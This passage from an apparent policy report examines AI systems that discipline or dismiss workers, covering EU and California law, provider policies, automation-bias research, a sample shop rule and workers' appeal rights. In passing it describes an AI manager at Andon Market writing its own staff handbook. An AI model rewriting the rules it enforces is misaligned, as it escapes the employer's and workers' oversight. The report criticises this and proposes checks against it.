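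A fixed-rule program that counts late arrivals mostly falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A general-purpose chatbot can be covered even if its maker never intended it for personnel work. An employer that turns one into a tool for deciding dismissals may take on the supplier's duties as well as its own, and few shops are equipped to fulfil them.

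These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect in July, delayed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment. Until then, the GDPR remains the main European restraint on AI dismissals for workers outside the platforms.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislators have passed two bills called the No Robo Bosses Act, both by Senator Jerry McNerney. The 2025 version, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the bill would also have applied to almost every other employment decision, from hiring to job assignments, covered independent contractors, and required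 most employers to notify workers before using such a system.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of employers' groups that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 7. Its letter, *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), makes four main complaints.

1. The definitions were so broad that simple scheduling software would trigger a notice, and workers would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them.
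2. A small business often doesn't know who built its software or which factors drive the output, and the supplier may refuse to tell it.
3. Workers' right to copies of their data could expose confidential information and take dozens of hours of staff time.
4. An employer couldn't act at once against a dangerous contractor. If a customer reported through an app that a contractor had behaved inappropriately, the company would have to investigate before it could end the contract.

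The complaint about danger deserves the most weight, since a customer could get hurt during the investigation. But it justifies suspending the contractor quickly, not ending the contract without human review. Paying the contractor for a few days while a manager makes phone calls would deal with most such cases. The Chamber's objection about small businesses supports the opposite conclusion, because an employer that can't find out what drives a system's output is in a poor position to fire anyone based on it.

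The complaint about notices was sound, and Newsom largely adopted it. He vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he criticised "unfocused notification requirements" in his letter, saying they reached "the most innocuous tools". According to Ogletree, another firm, he agreed that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers in certain cases but objected that the bill did not directly address misuse. He is not reported to have objected to having a person decide on dismissals, so the veto is weak evidence that such a rule is unworkable. The veto stood in March 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB7*, 2025).

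In its letter, the Chamber had suggested a narrower law that would limit notices to consequential decisions, such as termination or discipline, in which people had little or no involvement. McNerney's next bill came close to that, and the Chamber opposed it too.

### California's law of 30 September 2026

Newsom signed the second bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, is milder than the ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone that CBS News describes in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. From 1 July 2027, it imposes two rules that depend on how heavily the employer relies on the software.

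An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire a worker. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the output, using either the data behind it or other material such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The worker must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system.

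The word "or" in the corroboration rule gives employers considerable latitude. Suppose a program reports that the shop assistant was late three times. A reviewer who opens the time clock's data, sees 9.10, 9.07 and 9.12, and signs the form has probably corroborated the output, even though she never saw the text message about the school. The output was incomplete, but the employer may still use it unless the reviewer concludes that it was incomplete. The earlier June version was stricter because it required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026).

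Legislators also narrowed the law's reach. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that they changed "worker" to "employee" and removed deactivation from the main provisions. The rule therefore doesn't protect Amazon Flex drivers and other independent contractors. California's law covers employees at ordinary companies and public bodies but not most platform workers, while the EU's directive covers only platform workers.

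Several of the statute's terms will probably be disputed. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and that attendance trackers and customer ratings could count as automated decision systems if they produce scores or recommendations. It is less clear whether a plain count of late arrivals would qualify, because the definition includes data analytics but excludes calculators and databases. It is also unclear whether a cut in hours is a "disciplinary decision". If the employer calls it ordinary scheduling, the worker may have trouble showing otherwise, and the statute, unlike the directive, has no phrase covering similar harm.

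The law has two exceptions. A union can waive it in a collective agreement if the agreement sets pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. The statute doesn't specify how strong that protection must be. The law also doesn't apply where federal law or a federal contract requires such a system, or makes it reasonably necessary, for developing aircraft or defence products.

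Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes a manager six hours at $40 an hour, or $240. An employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews if it expected to get caught less than about 48% of the time. Employers risk more than the penalty, because the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal costs. But a dismissed worker has to persuade one of these officials to take up her case, because legislators removed the right to sue under the law herself from an earlier version.

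One provision helps the official by shifting the burden of proof. Once it is clear that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer holds most of the evidence about who decided. But the clause refers only to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and leaves out termination, apparently because of an editing mistake. An employer's lawyer might argue that the burden doesn't shift when a dismissal wasn't disciplinary.

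Employers' groups still think the law goes too far. While the bill was in the Assembly, the California Farm Bureau objected in *Farm Bureau-Opposed Employment Technology Bills Advance* (2026) that it would regulate many low-risk tools and increase legal liability. SHRM, the professional body for personnel managers, also opposed it. The complaint about low-risk tools is much weaker now, because the final version requires review and notice only when a tool helps to discipline or fire someone. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented the bill in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the United States. It may be a useful first step, but the dismissal at Andon Market would probably have complied with it. Staff there reviewed the AI's recommendation and could point to their own warnings to the employee, so the company would mainly have needed to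 check the record and send the notice.

### What the model providers forbid

The companies that supply AI models also set limits. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats employment decisions as a high-risk use. It requires customers to have a qualified professional review the model's output before it becomes final and to disclose the use of AI. Anthropic said at the time that these requirements apply to consumer-facing products, not to business-to-business interactions. An AI agent that a shop uses to manage its own staff doesn't clearly fit either category.

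On paper, OpenAI's rule resembles the recommending level, since the AI may propose a dismissal and a person has to look at it. But the rule is a term in a contract between the provider and the employer. The dismissed worker isn't a party to it and will seldom know which model her employer uses. The provider may be able to detect some misuse from what customers send to the model, and it can warn a customer or close its account. But it can't see whether a manager read the file before signing, because that happens outside the software.

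Providers can also change their policies at any time, so an employer should check the current version, and a union shouldn't accept a provider's policy in place of a clause in its own agreement. The policies still have some use, because a worker or journalist who learns that a company let a model fire people on its own can report the breach to the provider, which has a reputation to protect.

### How Wikipedia's editors limited a bot

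People subject to an automated system can sometimes set its limits themselves. *The rise of the bot boss*, from the University of Colorado's Leeds School of Business, describes a study of ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010. Jason Thatcher and four colleagues published the study in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders during the bot's approval process.

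ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it overruled contributors without a person's prior approval. Many contributors objected. They couldn't change the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee went back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, reduced its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Over time its error rate fell.

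The bot improved because people disputed its decisions, and employers who see such disputes as a delay might bear that in mind. Contributors knew about harmless edits that looked like vandalism, and the developers needed that information. Similarly, a shop's cashiers know which entrance is locked until nine and which till crashes.

Most workplaces lack several things that made the negotiation work. The debate was public, and the developers needed a committee's permission to run the bot. Contributors were volunteers who could criticise it without risking their income. Wikipedia could also let the bot act first and correct it later, because a wrongly deleted edit is easy to restore, while a wrongly fired worker may miss the rent before anybody reviews the mistake. The case supports giving workers a say over an AI manager's limits, but not letting the AI fire people while everyone learns from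 its errors.

Employers can at least copy the committee. The Platform Work Directive partly does this by requiring platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or substantially change it. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate.

### A rule for a 40-person shop

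The following rule shows how a small employer could put these limits on one page. It lets the AI make recommendations, but only a person may suspend or dismiss an employee.

1. Powers. The AI may record attendance and till differences, ask workers for explanations, and recommend a warning or dismissal to the store manager. It may not dismiss, suspend, demote or fine anyone.
2. Grounds. The AI may recommend dismissal only for theft, violence or threats, a serious safety breach, or repeated unexcused lateness or absence after a dated written warning. It must attach the evidence and the worker's explanation.
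3. Decision. The store manager decides after speaking to the worker, who may appeal to the owner.
4. Hours. The AI may not roster anyone for less than 80% of the weekly hours agreed at hiring, unless the worker asks for fewer or the store manager approves the cut in writing.
5. Open cases. The AI may have no more than two recommendations awaiting a decision. It must report immediate danger at any time.
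6. Suspension. Only the store manager or a shift supervisor may send a worker home, on full pay, for up to five working days. If nobody has decided by then, the worker returns.
7. Changes to rules. The AI may suggest a change but may not write, alter or reinterpret any rule it enforces, or its own instructions. The owner and the staff's elected representative must both sign each change. It takes effect after 14 days and covers only later conduct.
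8. Unenforced rules. Each month, a separate program compares the time clock and till records with the AI's log. For every rule it can check, it shows all staff how many breaches occurred and how many the AI recorded. If the AI recorded fewer than half over three months, the shop may not dismiss anyone under that rule until it has given a month's notice that it will enforce it again.
9. Switching off. The store manager may stop the AI at any time without giving a reason.

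The shop loses little time or money by having a person decide. If it dismissed 10% of its staff in a year, about the share that Amazon's Baltimore warehouse dismissed for inefficiency, it would have four cases. At six hours each, they would take the manager three working days and cost $960 at $40 an hour. A chain with 10,000 workers would spend more, but it also has more managers to share the work.

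The cap on open cases gives the manager time to consider each one properly. Two cases take her about 12 hours, probably as much as she can fit into a fortnight while running the shop. Without a cap, an agent that reviews every minute of camera footage could send her 30 recommendations on a Monday morning, and she would start approving them unread. The cap may force a serious case to wait behind two minor ones, so she should be free to drop a minor case to make room. If the AI reaches the limit every week, either the AI or the rules are too strict, or the shop has a roster problem that firing people won't solve.

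The clause on hours measures cuts against the hours agreed at hiring because a limit with a moving baseline would be easy to evade. If the AI could cut 20% from a worker's average over the previous eight weeks without approval, it could take her from 30 hours to 24, then to about 19, and then to 15, halving her income within six months.

The ban on changing rules is a response to Andon Market, where the agent wrote its own handbook. An AI that can redefine lateness can fire more people without adding to its list of grounds. Requiring the representative's signature also stops the owner from loosening the limits alone, but it slows urgent changes. A shop that discovers a new kind of refund fraud would have to wait two weeks before the AI could enforce a rule against it, and a manager would have to handle it in person until then.

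At Andon Market, the monthly report would have shown that the AI logged only six of the 17 late arrivals recorded by the time clock, or 35%. Under the rule, the company couldn't have dismissed the employee for lateness without first announcing that it would start enforcing the policy and giving him a month to improve. This gives habitually late employees an extra month, which is annoying for colleagues who arrive on time, but it prevents anyone from losing a job over conduct the AI had been accepting for weeks. A separate program has to write the report because an agent that has forgotten a rule can't be relied on to list it.

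Written limits on an AI manager's authority don't stop the owner from ignoring the AI and firing somebody himself. They bind him only if they are part of an employment contract or a union agreement, or if a court treats them as an implied contract. If he includes a disclaimer that they create no contractual rights, they restrict only the AI.

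## Making human review change outcomes

The one-page rule for the 40-person shop relies on the store manager to reject bad recommendations. Research on recruiters, lenders, police officers and judges gives little reason to expect that she will do so reliably just because the rule requires it. Whether she does depends largely on how the employer organises her work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice despite evidence against it. A manager might approve the shop assistant's dismissal even though her text message about the school is in the file. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't flag a problem. A manager might overlook a cashier who bullies colleagues because the AI never flagged him.

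Reviewers tend to approve an AI's recommendations partly because rejecting them takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. A reviewer may be able to approve a dismissal with one click, while refusing it can mean writing an explanation and having an awkward conversation with a supervisor.

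Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either make an effort to find out whether a candidate is good or save the effort and follow the AI. Let C be the effort of investigating, as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to her. She investigates only if, after seeing the AI's signal, she thinks the chance that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she investigates when that chance is between 10% and 90% and follows the AI otherwise. A more accurate AI leaves fewer cases in that range, so she investigates less, and the mistakes it still makes go through. Their joint decisions can then be worse than they would be with a less accurate AI.

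Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, for which he had real test results. Some worked with an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others with one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. The recruiters with the better AI were less accurate. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. An employer should expect reviewers to pay less attention as their confidence in the system grows, though it shouldn't respond by buying a worse AI.

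### Experiments on following and overruling an AI

Reviewers can also adopt an AI's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendation chose a mostly white group 49% of the time. The share rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Even participants who thought the AI's advice was poor sometimes shifted their choices substantially towards it.

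The participants were recruited online, and most had little or no hiring experience. Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI was also a reasonable way to break a tie, and the discrimination was visible only across many choices. A dismissal file usually contains evidence for or against dismissal, so a reviewer might approve an unfounded dismissal much less than 90% of the time. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot see the overall pattern any better than those participants could.

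A larger experiment with professionals found much weaker obedience. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

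Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The generic AI still shifted choices against women and Italians, and participants overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

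People followed the AI to different degrees in the two experiments, perhaps because the European participants were professionals with money at stake and had real differences between applicants to consider. Participants in both were poor at resisting bad advice in particular, which matters more for dismissals. A reviewer is useful only if she stops wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and her overall rate of agreement doesn't measure that.

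*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on earlier research, the paper similarly found little evidence that people could provide any of these forms of oversight. Police officers in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from algorithms' advice, but many did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

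Green's second criticism is that human oversight makes a faulty system look safe. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the companies that supplied the technology also blamed the officers. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers served as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, and a person who reviews dismissals could do the same.

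Some evidence is more encouraging. Green himself cites a study of a Pennsylvania child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination brought gains where the AI alone was no better than people. Nobody has shown that AI outperforms managers at judging excuses or quarrels between colleagues, so human review is most likely to help in those cases.

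### From hiring and lending to dismissal

None of these experiments tested reviews of proposed dismissals. Haste, effort and misplaced confidence probably affect those reviews too, since their effects arise from how people read any file, but the size of the effects may differ.

In some respects, reviewers should be more careful with a dismissal than with a hiring decision. A reviewer may know the worker, whereas a recruiter sees only a CV. A wrongly dismissed worker can argue, and colleagues will notice, while a wrongly rejected applicant usually says nothing. Dismissing someone also feels more serious than leaving them off a shortlist.

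Other differences work against the worker. A recruiter generally has no stake in which stranger gets an interview, while a manager may have wanted a particular cashier gone for months. The AI's recommendation then gives the manager a respectable reason to do what she already wanted, and the European experiment suggests that people are most willing to follow an AI when it agrees with them. Dismissals are also much rarer than rejections, which changes how much anyone should trust the AI's flags.

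### A worked example with 189 flags

In a hypothetical company of 10,000 workers, 100 have done something that merits dismissal. The company's AI flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 people. The reviewer therefore receives 189 flags, of which 99 (52%) are wrong.

The supplier could truthfully advertise this AI as 98.9% accurate, because it gives the right answer for 9,891 of the 10,000 workers. A reviewer who has heard only that figure will assume that almost every flag is correct. In Dell'Acqua's model, she would stop investigating. If the employer told her that about half the flags are wrong, she would have good reason to investigate. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many workers merit dismissal. If 500 workers did instead of 100, the same AI would produce 545 flags and only 17% would be wrong.

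The table compares two reviewers. The careful one overturns half of the wrong flags but also mistakenly spares 10% of the workers who merit dismissal. The hurried one overturns only 5% of the wrong flags and spares no one who merits dismissal.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total time | 142 hours | 6 hours |
| Workers dismissed | 131 | 184 |
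| Wrongfully dismissed | 50 | 94 |
| Recommendations refused | 31% | 3% |

Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a human must make the decision. The careful one spends about 135 more hours and prevents about 45 wrongful dismissals. Preventing each one therefore takes roughly three hours of a manager's time, which costs the company $120 at $40 an hour. She also keeps nine people who should have been dismissed. For most employers, the careful review is still well worth it, given how much losing a job can harm a worker.

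Even so, 38% of the dismissals she approves are wrongful. Better review can't fully make up for an AI that wrongly flags so many people. If the company halved the AI's rate of false flags to 0.5%, even the hurried reviewer would approve 47 wrongful dismissals, slightly fewer than the careful one approves now. Green similarly argues that an algorithm which needs frequent overruling should be improved or abandoned. The employer should improve both the AI and the review, since a careful reviewer working with the improved AI would approve about 25 wrongful dismissals. It would also have to check that she doesn't become less careful as the flags become more accurate.

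The figure for the share of mistakes each reviewer catches is invented. No study has measured this share for dismissals, but an employer can measure it for its own reviewers.

### Judging the file before seeing the recommendation

The reviewer should read the records and write down what she would do, such as dismiss, warn or take no action, before the software shows her the AI's recommendation. Green considers this kind of forced first judgement one of the more promising remedies, and cites experiments in which it improved joint decisions. Recording the first judgement also makes it possible to identify the AI's effect on the final one, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) notes of its own experiment, in which workers classified images before seeing an AI's suggestion. If the reviewer writes "warn" and changes it to "dismiss" a minute after seeing the recommendation, the employer can ask her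 why.

A reviewer's first judgement is only partly independent if she sees only flagged workers, because she knows the AI has recommended dismissing each of them. The employer can mix in files from workers the AI did not flag. If these make up a quarter of the files she reviews, the company in the example adds 63 files and about 47 hours of work. The employer must promise that an unflagged file can't lead to a dismissal, because otherwise mixing in these files would put those workers' jobs at risk.

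Deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation doesn't fully protect a reviewer from a persuasive AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. Everyone made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a personality rating, which they knew the AI lacked. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

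The extra fact raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15 points among those who saw the long version. Those who read the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew the AI lacked something important. The short version had a similar effect. Because everyone decided first, the experiment can't show how much deciding first helped. It suggests that an employer should be wary of giving a reviewer several fluent paragraphs about a worker's declining commitment. A note such as "Third late arrival, 9.12, see clock record" is better because the reviewer can check it. Her own reasons for the decision should come from the records and from the worker.

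### Hearing the worker first

In the same experiment, having a fact that the AI lacked added at least 15 points of accuracy, while hiding the AI's reasoning preserved only about three. Chen and colleagues made personality count most in the task, so the gain is larger than a real reviewer could expect. But the comparison supports spending time finding out what the AI doesn't know, and the worker is usually the best person to ask.

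The reviewer should talk to the worker before seeing the recommendation, so that she listens for what happened rather than for confirmation. In the shop assistant's case, a five-minute phone call would reveal that the school opened late, even if the text message had gone missing. Of the four drivers in the Dutch appeal case against Uber, the court accepted the dismissal of only the one who had had such a conversation.

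*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a broader argument for this step. Most work on human oversight examines whether the professional using the AI still exercises good judgement, but the paper argues that the central question is whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. By that standard, a manager's careful review is not enough if the manager never speaks to the worker. No experiment has yet compared dismissals with and without a prior hearing, so the case for a hearing rests on fairness and on the value of the missing facts the worker could supply.

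### Time and the freedom to refuse

The recruitment platform study found that the longer human recruiters deliberated, the fairer their lists were. Careful recruiters may simply take longer, so this doesn't prove that more time would improve a careless recruiter's decisions. But too little time is almost certainly harmful. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. A store manager who opens a long AI-written file ten minutes before closing is in that position.

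An employer can protect time for reviews by putting them on the rota, away from the shop floor, and by never setting a target for how many are completed. For the company with 10,000 workers, 142 hours a year is less than four weeks of one person's time, so refusing to set it aside would save very little money.

Formal authority to refuse is also not enough on its own. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's view. When this clashed with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Employers should therefore give reviewers written instructions to refuse weak cases, include examples, and leave refusals out of reviewers' performance reviews.

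Reviewers should also have to write a full explanation to approve a dismissal, but only one sentence to refuse it. Some public agencies instead require staff who override an algorithm to write a justification and get a supervisor's consent, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. If refusing a dismissal takes a paragraph and a second signature while approving it takes a click, the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that reviewers will approve it.

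### Separating the reviewer from whoever prompted the AI

A manager who asks an AI whether a difficult cashier is "right for the shop" and then approves its answer may only be approving her own opinion in better prose, so the answer doesn't count as a second opinion. At Andon Market, staff of the same company both hinted at the outcome and approved it.

The reviewer should be someone who didn't ask for the recommendation and doesn't report to the person who did. A chain can send the file to the manager of another branch. A shop with one manager might use the owner, or pay an outside adviser for the four or so cases it has a year. After making her first judgement, the reviewer should see every instruction and message the AI received about the worker, because she can't detect a leading question from the recommendation alone.

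An outside reviewer knows less about the job and may miss details such as a back door that sticks in wet weather. The worker can tell her some of this, but her unfamiliarity is still a real drawback. No experiment in this field has tested whether independent reviewers stop more mistakes. The argument for using them is that they reduce the risk of a conflict of interest, and that risk is obvious enough that an employer needn't wait for an experiment.

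### Planting cases with known answers

Airports keep their security staff alert by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An employer can keep reviewers alert by adding invented dismissal files to the cases they review. It can reuse the paired files that tested the AI if it attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them.

Twenty such files would be enough to tell the two reviewers in the example apart. On average, the careful one would stop ten dismissals and the hurried one would stop one. If the employer set the pass mark at five, the careful reviewer would have less than a 1% chance of failing, and the hurried one less than a 1% chance of passing. At 45 minutes a file, the test would take 15 hours. It should also include files on some invented workers who clearly merit dismissal, or a reviewer could pass by refusing every dismissal.

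Wilson and colleagues used a version of this method to check attention. The fifth CV in each round showed experience in a different occupation, and the AI never recommended that candidate. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%. The researchers discarded those rounds, but when an employer's reviewers are this careless, people lose their jobs.

The test files must have answers that the facts settle. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is often unclear what the unbiased decision would have been, particularly on questions of fairness, which makes it hard to prove that an AI swayed a reviewer. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Invented files avoid this uncertainty in simple cases, but they can't show how well someone judges a dispute in which two honest people disagree. Reviewers should know that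 the employer uses test files, but not which ones they are. In a small shop, the manager would realise at once that a colleague was invented, so the files would have to come from another business with the names changed.

An employer should run this test before the system goes live. Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that their form of human oversight works and submit that evidence for public approval. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, suggests comparing people working alone, people with the AI's prediction, people who also see reasons linked to evidence, and a system that can pass on a case or ask for more information. If a firm's managers do worse with the recommendations than without them, the firm should turn the recommendations off and use the AI only to collect records.

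### Signs of empty review in the records

Someone outside the company, such as a union officer or a labour inspector, may have to judge the review from its paperwork. The most familiar warning sign is a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system. According to Green, guidance from European and British regulators treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The hurried reviewer's 97% agreement rate is damning only because half the flags are wrong. A test with planted files, or a second review of a sample of real ones, would reveal that.

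Very short reviews are harder to excuse, since two minutes leaves no time to speak to the worker. An inspector should ask for the time of each decision as well as the average review time, because a monthly average would hide 15 approvals made between 4.40 and 5.10 on a Friday afternoon. A long review time is weaker evidence, since a file can stay open over lunch. Dell'Acqua also recorded which sections of each application the recruiters opened, and an employer's software can do the same. That record would show if the reviewer never opened the message about the school, even if the file was on her screen for a long time.

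Copied reasons are the third sign. The inspector can compare the reviewer's explanations with the AI's and count how many repeat them word for word or say only "reviewed and agreed". But a chatbot can reword the same reason for every case, so a better check is whether each explanation contains something the AI's summary left out, such as the worker's answer or a colleague's account. If hardly any do, the reviewer has probably added nothing to the decision.

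### Why a high refusal rate proves little

A reviewer's refusal rate shows that she is willing to reject recommendations, but not whether she rejects the right ones. An employer could cite the careful reviewer's 31% refusal rate, but a reviewer who refused 31% of the 189 flags at random would have the same rate. Both would dismiss about 131 people, but the random reviewer would wrongfully dismiss 68 of them, compared with the careful reviewer's 50. She would also spare 28 workers who merited dismissal, compared with the careful reviewer's nine.

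People often overrule a system for bad reasons. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied companies that had introduced a job test, and found that managers who more often overruled its recommendations made worse hires. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites research from the same year as showing that managers often overrule algorithms because of personal bias, not because they have information the algorithm lacks. A shop manager might refuse to dismiss her friends but approve every other dismissal the system recommends. Green reports that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An employer should therefore compare managers' refusals across groups of workers as well as counting them.

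Overruling the AI can also hurt the worker. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines lending, considers it most troubling when the model cautiously favours an applicant and the human lender still turns them down. The equivalent at work is a manager who dismisses the assistant even though the AI found the lateness excused. A log that counts only refused dismissals would miss this. The employer should also keep a record of the AI's findings in the worker's favour and require the manager to explain why she rejected them.

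The employer should have a second person, who knows neither the AI's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision, judge a random sample of both approved and rejected dismissals. Setting a target for rejections would make the reviews worse, because a reviewer who has to reject one dismissal in ten will find one to reject, and may spare the worker who complains loudest. Following the spared workers for a year would reveal some who should have been dismissed, but it can't reveal who was wrongly dismissed, because those people no longer work there and can't show that the decision was wrong.

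## Giving dismissed workers reasons and a working appeal

A dismissed worker can correct a mistake that the AI and its reviewer both missed, but only if she finds out what they relied on and reaches someone who can reverse the decision. Suppose the shop assistant's case had not involved the late school opening, and the time clock had recorded her arriving at 9.10, 9.07 and 9.12 within 30 days. On the second morning, the clock was running nine minutes fast after a power cut, and she had arrived at 8.58. She was late only twice, so the three-strikes rule doesn't apply. But the AI manager counted three late arrivals, the reviewer found three in the log, and every document in her file supports dismissal.

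### A warning and a notice she can check

A warning helps her most if it comes while people still remember that morning. If the shop messages her that day to say it recorded her arrival at 9.07, she can object at once, and a colleague will remember the power cut. A month later, neither may know which morning it was. The shop should therefore tell workers about each late record the same day, and a formal warning should list the dates and times, the rule, and what will happen after another breach.

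If the shop then considers dismissing her, it should tell her the rule, the three arrivals, the device that recorded them, the deadline for her answer and the name of a person she can talk to. Citing only "persistent lateness" is too vague, because she can't check the individual entries for mistakes.

Platform workers in Australia have had a right to both steps since February 2025, under the Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024). A platform must generally warn a worker in writing before deactivating him. If the problem continues, it must send a preliminary notice with enough information for a reasonable person to understand the reason. The worker can answer in writing or orally, ask to discuss the notice with a company representative, and bring a supporter such as a union official, though not a lawyer acting professionally.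 A human must consider his answer, and the company must make any inquiries that the answer reasonably calls for. It may then close the account only for a valid reason that it reasonably believes has been established.

The Code protects only people who have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. An average of 60 paid hours a month counts as regular work, but time spent waiting for orders is excluded. The Code also doesn't apply to serious misconduct. If a customer's complaint would justify deactivation if true, and the worker doesn't answer it adequately, the Code treats the company as having reasonable grounds. A vague notice is therefore dangerous, because the worker may not know what an adequate answer would be.

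Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* describes such a notice. Uber told an Australian driver that riders had reported him for "multiple instances of discrimination", and closed his account two weeks later. When he asked for details of some complaints, Uber's chatbot sent replies that Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran of the Fair Work Commission, the country's employment tribunal, called "nonsensical". She ordered Uber to reinstate him. The complaints were too general for him to answer properly or to look for evidence such as dashcam footage, and Uber had not investigated them adequately.

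### Access to the records

The shop assistant needs the raw entries from the clock, including those of her colleagues that morning, with their names removed if necessary. If four people who normally arrive on time all clocked in about nine minutes late, the most likely explanation is a fault in the clock. The till has its own clock and may show that she logged in at 8.59. The shop holds all this evidence, and she might not know that the till records exist, so the notice should list the systems that hold data about the disputed morning.

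In the EU, a dismissed worker can ask for her own data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The employer normally has a month to answer, which is too long if she has a week to appeal. An employer that wants a fair appeal should attach the records to the dismissal notice, or start the appeal period only once she has them.

Platforms often leave workers to collect the evidence themselves. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* promises to discount low ratings caused by things outside a driver's control, and describes an in-app recording feature that drivers can use to prove a report false. A recording is excellent evidence if the driver switched it on, but it can't capture a fault in the company's own systems. Knowles and Green (2026) report in *Uber deactivation blunder* that a Chicago driver lost income after Uber, by her account, mistakenly marked her valid temporary licence as fraudulent. She took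 the problem to a television station. Uber told the station that AI was not responsible, but it made little difference to the driver whether a person or a program had created the false record.

### What an explanation must disclose

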